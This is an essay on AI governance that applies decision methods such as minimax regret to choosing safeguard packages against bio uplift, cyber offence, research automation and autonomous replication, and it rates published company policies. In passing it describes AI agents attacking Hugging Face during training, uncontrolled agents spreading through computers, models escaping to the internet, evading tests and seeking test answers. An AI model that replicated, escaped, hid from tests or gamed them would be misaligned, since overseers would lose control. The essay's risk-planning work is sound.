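Evaluators' warnings can't help a hospital whose computers have already stopped working. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence against AI risks and say it must become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If so, restricting access and training models to behave well would never be enough, because somebody would always have a model without those protections.

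They also expect the pace of AI's effects on society to depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what the models can do. AI may find drugs quickly, for example, but clinical trials still take years. Two of the three had made a similar case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay that compares AI with electricity and the internet. They take research automation seriously but doubt it is close, partly because expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents produced in their tests.

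The main objection is that society may adapt too slowly if research automation comes first. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, and that companies must slow down so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Slow organisations delay defences as well as AI's benefits. For example, a water company might need two years to replace its control systems. If AI progress doubled its pace, the company would face four years' worth of normal progress before it finished.

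Attackers may not face the same delays, since a criminal gang doesn't need a regulator's approval or a new budget before it tries a better model. So slow institutions make society safer only where attackers also face a bottleneck. A biological attacker must still do difficult laboratory work, but cyberattackers face much less of a bottleneck. The objection is strongest if research automation comes first and quickly produces better hacking models, and weaker if the next danger is biological.

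Kapoor and colleagues partly answer this by treating bottlenecks as problems to solve. They would ask how to make drug trials faster, and a government could ask the same about a water company's repairs. They also accept that slowing AI can gain valuable time. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei wants the law to impose a 60-to-90-day version of Anthropic's 14-day wait. Many organisations could install a round of urgent software fixes in that time, but replacing a water company's control systems or building a disease surveillance network would take longer. Governments would therefore have to start that work before they knew which capability it would be needed for.

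## Comparing whole packages across the possible orders

Safeguards draw on the same limited staff, money and computing power, so a developer or government has to choose which combination, or package, to adopt. Usually it has to choose before it knows which dangerous capability will arrive first. Statisticians, military planners and water engineers have faced similar choices, and four of their methods fit this one well.

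### Planning without a forecast

Savage (1951), in *The Theory of Statistical Decision*, proposed the simplest method. For each possible case, the planner works out each package's regret, which is how much worse it does than the best package for that case. The planner then picks the package whose largest regret is smallest. This rule, known as minimax regret, needs no probabilities. It is also less pessimistic than judging each package by its worst outcome alone, because even in a case that is terrible under every package, regret counts only the harm that a better choice would have avoided.

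*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar and colleagues, 1993) describes a method, developed at RAND for the US Army, that starts from an existing plan. Planners list the plan's assumptions and identify those that are both load-bearing (the plan would need major changes if they failed) and vulnerable (plausible events could make them fail). For each of these, they choose signposts that would warn of failure, shaping actions that help keep the assumption true, and hedging actions in case it fails anyway.

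Google DeepMind, for example, assumes that the people a model would help most with a biological weapon are unlikely to be able to steal it. If cyber offence arrives first, that assumption becomes vulnerable, because an amateur could use one model to help steal another. A serious break-in by people with little skill would be a signpost. Tighter protection of the model's weights would be a shaping action, and screening DNA orders would be a hedge, since it still works after a theft.

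Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, relies on computing power. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) explains that planners run a model on hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions instead of starting with a best estimate of the future. They look for the conditions under which each plan fails, then revise the plan and test it again. People who disagree about what will happen can still agree that a plan fails under certain conditions.

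The fourth method maps the possible routes from one measure to the next. Haasnoot and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways*, tested it on water management in the Rhine delta. For example, a dike protects a town until the water rises past a certain point, after which the town needs another measure. Planners watch signposts that show when to switch. They have to decide before the old measure stops working, because the new one takes time to build.

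Limits on who may use a hacking model also stop working once an open model can do the same things. If an open model matches Astra in March or April 2027, a four-month programme to repair public systems would have to start in November or December 2026, while the limits still seemed to be working.

Signposts can be hard to read, as a RAND crisis exercise showed. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran the same scenario four times with people playing senior US officials. The players faced a massive cyberattack that the government was struggling to trace. At first they favoured incompatible responses, depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. About a week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading through the world's computers.

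The first visible sign of autonomous replication could look just like cyber offence, so a government with a separate plan for each might start with the wrong one. Players in a two-hour game asked for faster ways to analyse AI models and attacks, backup systems for critical infrastructure, and a response plan written in advance. The game shows what officials would be missing, but not that these measures would work.

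The forum post *Rebooting AI Governance* argues for using such methods in AI policy more widely. Another, *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, recommends testing policies on thousands of generated scenarios, because preparing for the one to three most likely is often futile. RAND has started with single crises and left open whether it will later compare results across its scenarios.

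Amodei's account of earlier AI policy resembles adaptive planning. Nobody knew what form AI's effects would take, so many safety advocates supported measures that kept options open or gave the world better information, such as transparency laws and export controls on chips. He thinks these measures are not enough.

### A worked example

Suppose a government is choosing among four packages. The release package consists mostly of filters and vetted access. The internal-security package focuses on protecting weights and on rules for a company's own use of models. The pace package relies on pauses and speed limits. The layered package combines some measures from each of the other three.

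The numbers in this table are invented. They represent the harm left under each package, from 0 (none) to 10 (worst).

| Package | Research automation first | Cyber offence first | Bio uplift first | Replication first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 9 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| Internal security | 4 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Pace | 3 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Layered | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

If research automation comes first, the pace package has the best score, 3. The release package scores 9, so its regret is 9 − 3 = 6. Subtracting the best score in each column from every score in that column gives all the regrets.

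| Package | Research automation first | Cyber offence first | Bio uplift first | Replication first | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Internal security | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Pace | 0 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Layered | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The layered package is the minimax regret choice because it never does much worse than the best package, although it is not the best in any of the four cases.

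A planner willing to use probabilities may disagree. If each capability is equally likely to come first, internal security has the lowest average loss at 4.5, compared with 4.75 for the layered package and 5.5 for each of the others. Internal security does better than the layered package if research automation or replication comes first, equally well if cyber offence does, and worse only if bio uplift does.

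The choice therefore turns on how likely bio uplift is to come first. Call that chance p, and let the other three capabilities share the rest equally. The expected losses are then:

- **Internal security:** 4 + 2p
- **Layered:** 5 − p
- **Release:** 20/3 − 14p/3
- **Pace:** 5 + 2p, which is always one more than internal security

Internal security is best when p is below 1/3. The layered package is best from 1/3 to 5/11, or about 45%, and the release package is best above that. Two planners who put p at 5% and 30% would make the same choice, so they don't need to settle their disagreement. Robust decision making extends this search to many uncertain quantities at once, such as how much the first arrival speeds up the others and how long each safeguard takes to build.

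The table also shows which numbers could change the minimax choice. Internal security has only one large regret, the 4 it gets if bio uplift comes first. If better filters for biology cut its loss in that case from 6 to 3, its largest regret would fall to 1 and it would replace the layered package as the minimax choice. Raising the layered package's loss from 5 to 6 in the research automation case would not change the choice.

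Those arguments will often be about whose harm counts. A company that sells access to its models may see little harm in a wide release, while a hospital that expects more attacks will see a lot of it. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, wants experts, decision-makers and the public to work out such plans together. Doing this for AI safeguards would at least keep the companies from filling in the whole table themselves.

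Minimax regret has a well-known flaw, which Chernoff (1954) pointed out in *Rational Selection of Decision Functions*: adding an option that nobody would choose can change which of the others the rule selects. Suppose someone adds a complete halt to AI research, with an invented loss of 0 if research automation comes first and 9 in every other case. The halt's largest regret is 7, so the rule rejects it. But adding it lowers the smallest loss in the research automation column from 3 to 0. This raises the layered package's largest regret to 5, while internal security's stays at 4, so the rule now selects internal security.

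Planners can limit this problem by listing only packages that somebody could adopt, but the problem remains here because people disagree about whether a halt is possible. Amodei thinks it isn't, while Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty to bring about a halt. The two sides could agree on every number in the original table and still get different answers from the same rule.

Another rule is to choose the package that does well enough in the most cases. Philosophers call this robust satisficing, and *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020) examines it as a rule for long-term policy. The result depends on what loss counts as good enough, so the planner has to defend that limit as well as the loss figures. If the limit is 5, the layered package passes in all four cases and the internal-security package in three. If the limit is 4, the layered package passes in only one case, and the release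 and internal-security packages pass in two each.

Mogensen and Thorstad raise two difficulties with the rule. It may seem sensible only because people are implicitly using probabilities. In this example, counting cases gives each one the same weight, much as assigning them equal probabilities would. It is also unclear why anyone should settle for "good enough" when they could look for the best option and still care about robustness. Neither difficulty makes these methods useless, but a planner should report the results of more than one, so that readers can see when the layered package wins on regret but loses on the average.

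### What the published packages assume

No one can put real figures on the losses under the packages that companies have published, but each package's wording shows which dangerous capabilities it would cover if they arrived first. The table rates four policies and one proposed law. "Works" means the package requires a relevant safeguard where the harm would start. "Partly" means it covers only some routes to harm or attaches a major condition, and "silent" means it requires nothing specific. Each entry also names an assumption the package depends on, usually without stating it.

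| Package | Bio uplift first | Cyber offence first | AI research automation first | Autonomous replication first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.2 (May 2025) | Works, if no state targets the company's weights | Partly, if there is time to write a threshold later | Works, if security against states is ready in time | Partly, if models master ordinary programming first |
| Anthropic 3.4 (July 2026) | Works, if filters stay ahead of jailbreaks | Silent; assumes cyberattacks won't cause a catastrophe | Partly, if Anthropic leads or its rivals are careful | Partly, if the model already does sensitive work |
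| OpenAI 2 (April 2025) | Works, if the danger starts at release | Works, if tests are contained | Partly, if cyber offence has already arrived | Partly, if copies spread by hacking |
| Google DeepMind 3.1 (April 2026) | Works, if amateurs can't steal the weights | Partly, if the model does no harm before release | Works, if the early speed-up does little harm | Partly, if tests can detect stealth |
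| Amodei's proposal (November 2026) | Works, if only leading companies can build such a model | Works, if testers can contain the model | Works, if the waiting period is long enough | Partly, if tests find the ability before an escape |

All five packages work if bio uplift comes first, and none fully works if replication does. A government that adopted any of them would therefore be relying on replication not coming first.

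Anthropic's older policy, version 2.2, does at least as well in every column as the newer version 3.4. If the ratings are right, no belief about the order in which capabilities arrive is a reason to prefer version 3.4. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised that if it could not yet secure a model properly, it would pause training of other models at least as capable and, as a last resort, delete the unsecured model's weights. It also listed cyber operations as a capability that might need stronger safeguards, and promised to test for it and consider tiered access limits.

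Version 2.2 also had an early checkpoint for research automation, which a model reached once it could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. By then, Anthropic aimed to be at or near its ASL-3 security standard and would begin testing for other risks. It said replication might deserve similar attention then. The checkpoint would help if models become good programmers before they can replicate, which seems likely but isn't certain.

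The newer policy has advantages that the ratings omit, including a research threshold that a forecast can trigger and regular reports on internal models. The table also gives version 2.2 full credit for promises that Anthropic has since withdrawn, even though a promise offers no protection if a company drops it when it becomes burdensome.

Anthropic's two remaining promises to delay, which are conditional on its lead or its rivals' safeguards, also depend on which dangerous capability arrives first. Both apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for research automation. If cyber offence, bio uplift or replication came first, neither promise would apply, and any pause would be the company's choice.

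For models used inside the company, OpenAI's High level clearly requires safeguards against misalignment if cyber offence arrives, but not if research automation does. Google DeepMind's internal rules cover research automation but not cyber misuse. Which policy is better therefore depends on which capability arrives first, and a company choosing between them has to guess. A company that combined the two rules would not need to.

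Google DeepMind's research rule requires the company to have its safeguards in place before it releases the model or puts it to high-risk internal use, but not before it develops the model further. If the danger arises during training, as it did with the agents that attacked Hugging Face, the review could come too late.

Amodei's proposal is the broadest. According to Parekh, companies would have to assess risks whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use. The government or licensed testers could block internal training as well as releases, and companies could not train or deploy models past certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety. In June, according to Axios, Amodei wanted loss-of-control tests, which could include tests of replication.

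The proposal would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. That limit matters little if research automation comes first, since the leading companies are the most likely to achieve it. It matters much more for bio uplift, because a smaller developer could publish a model that helps amateurs make biological weapons long after the leading companies have added filters to theirs.

Existing liability law would cover some of the gaps. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's argument that companies should remain responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation. This kind of liability applies even if no one listed the relevant capability in advance. But a court can award damages only after the harm, and no company could pay for a pandemic. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that liability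 is vital but isn't enough on its own.

Amodei's package is also the only one of the five that no one has adopted. Anthropic has started on parts of it, but only as experiments. For now, a planner should treat the proposal as a draft law and credit Anthropic only for what it is doing.

### Does preparing for everything weaken everything?

A company that prepares for four capabilities has less to spend on the most likely one. Security alone is expensive. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic expected that meeting its ASL-3 security standard would require roughly 5 to 10% of its employees to work on security and related areas. If each of the four capabilities needed a separate programme of that size, together they would require 20 to 40% of the company's staff.

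Suppose, in the worked example, that spreading the effort adds the same amount to the layered package's loss in every case. By minimax regret, the package stays ahead until the addition reaches 2 points, when it ties with internal security. By expected loss, its lead is at most 0.2 points, when p is 40%, so with any larger addition it is never the best choice. A planner who trusts the probabilities therefore has a good case for specialising.

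In practice, though, the four programmes would share much of their work. Moving a model's weights to a few controlled machines makes them harder for both a spy and an escaping model to copy. During its training delay, Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). That count doesn't measure how serious the issues were, but the company could start fixing them without knowing which capability would come first.

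The objection is much stronger for safeguards that have little in common. Biology filters don't slow AI research, and a speed limit on research doesn't stop amateurs from misusing a model they can already download. A developer that can't do both well may have to choose between them, in which case the probability of each order matters.

### Isn't part of the order already known?

By December 2026, developers had announced thresholds for bio uplift, cyber offence and research automation, in that order, so it would be odd to plan as if any of the four capabilities could still come first.

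Such knowledge should change the choice. If the planner in the worked example could rule out bio uplift as the first arrival, internal security's largest regret would fall from 4 to 1, while the layered package's would stay at 2. Internal security would then be the better choice under either rule. A planner who kept the bio uplift column to look open-minded would pick the wrong package.

But the announcements are limited evidence of the order in which the capabilities will arrive. They concern particular thresholds at two companies, and Google DeepMind's early warnings came in a different order. A developer of open models could also reach the capabilities in a different order from the leading developers, and its users would have the model without filters.

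Two important capabilities, replication and the more severe level of bio uplift, have also yet to arrive. If the invented losses applied to whichever comes next, the largest regret would be 4 for both the release and internal-security packages, 5 for the pace package and 2 for the layered one. The layered package still does best even though part of the order is known, because the two remaining dangers call for different safeguards. This calculation leaves out the capabilities that have already arrived, but a developer still has to maintain its safeguards against them.

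### Vague promises that seem to fit every case

A company that promises to "manage all serious risks responsibly" could appear to cover every column of the table while committing to almost nothing. A comparison that rewards coverage can encourage such promises.

Some of the published packages have this weakness. Anthropic now recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that their models are safe, and acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. Google DeepMind allows a model to go ahead once the company judges the remaining risk acceptable. When a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI writes that standard itself, so it largely controls how long the halt lasts.

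One remedy is to rate each promise by the least a company could do and still keep it. Google DeepMind's rating for research automation would then fall from "works" to "partly", because the company could judge a risk acceptable when most outsiders would not. Anthropic's biology promise would hold up better, because the company has said that its filters will be at least as robust as its first ones, and an outsider with access to both could test that.

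Precise promises can be weak too. An outsider with access could easily check whether Anthropic had kept to its 14-day wait, but the wait would still be too short. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares it to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude might come between the start of runaway self-improvement and the most dangerous systems. Six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days. Six waits of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for the law would add up to 12 to 18 months, enough to finish some safeguards that take a year to build.

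A serious argument for vague commitments is that specific ones can be too rigid, as Anthropic found when it listed controls for future models. But a company can stay flexible by promising a specific result and leaving the method open. For example, it could promise to stop any research model within an hour of its reaching the internet without permission. The promise would apply whether the model was looking for test answers, attacking a company or copying itself, and people could check the logs to see whether the company had kept it.
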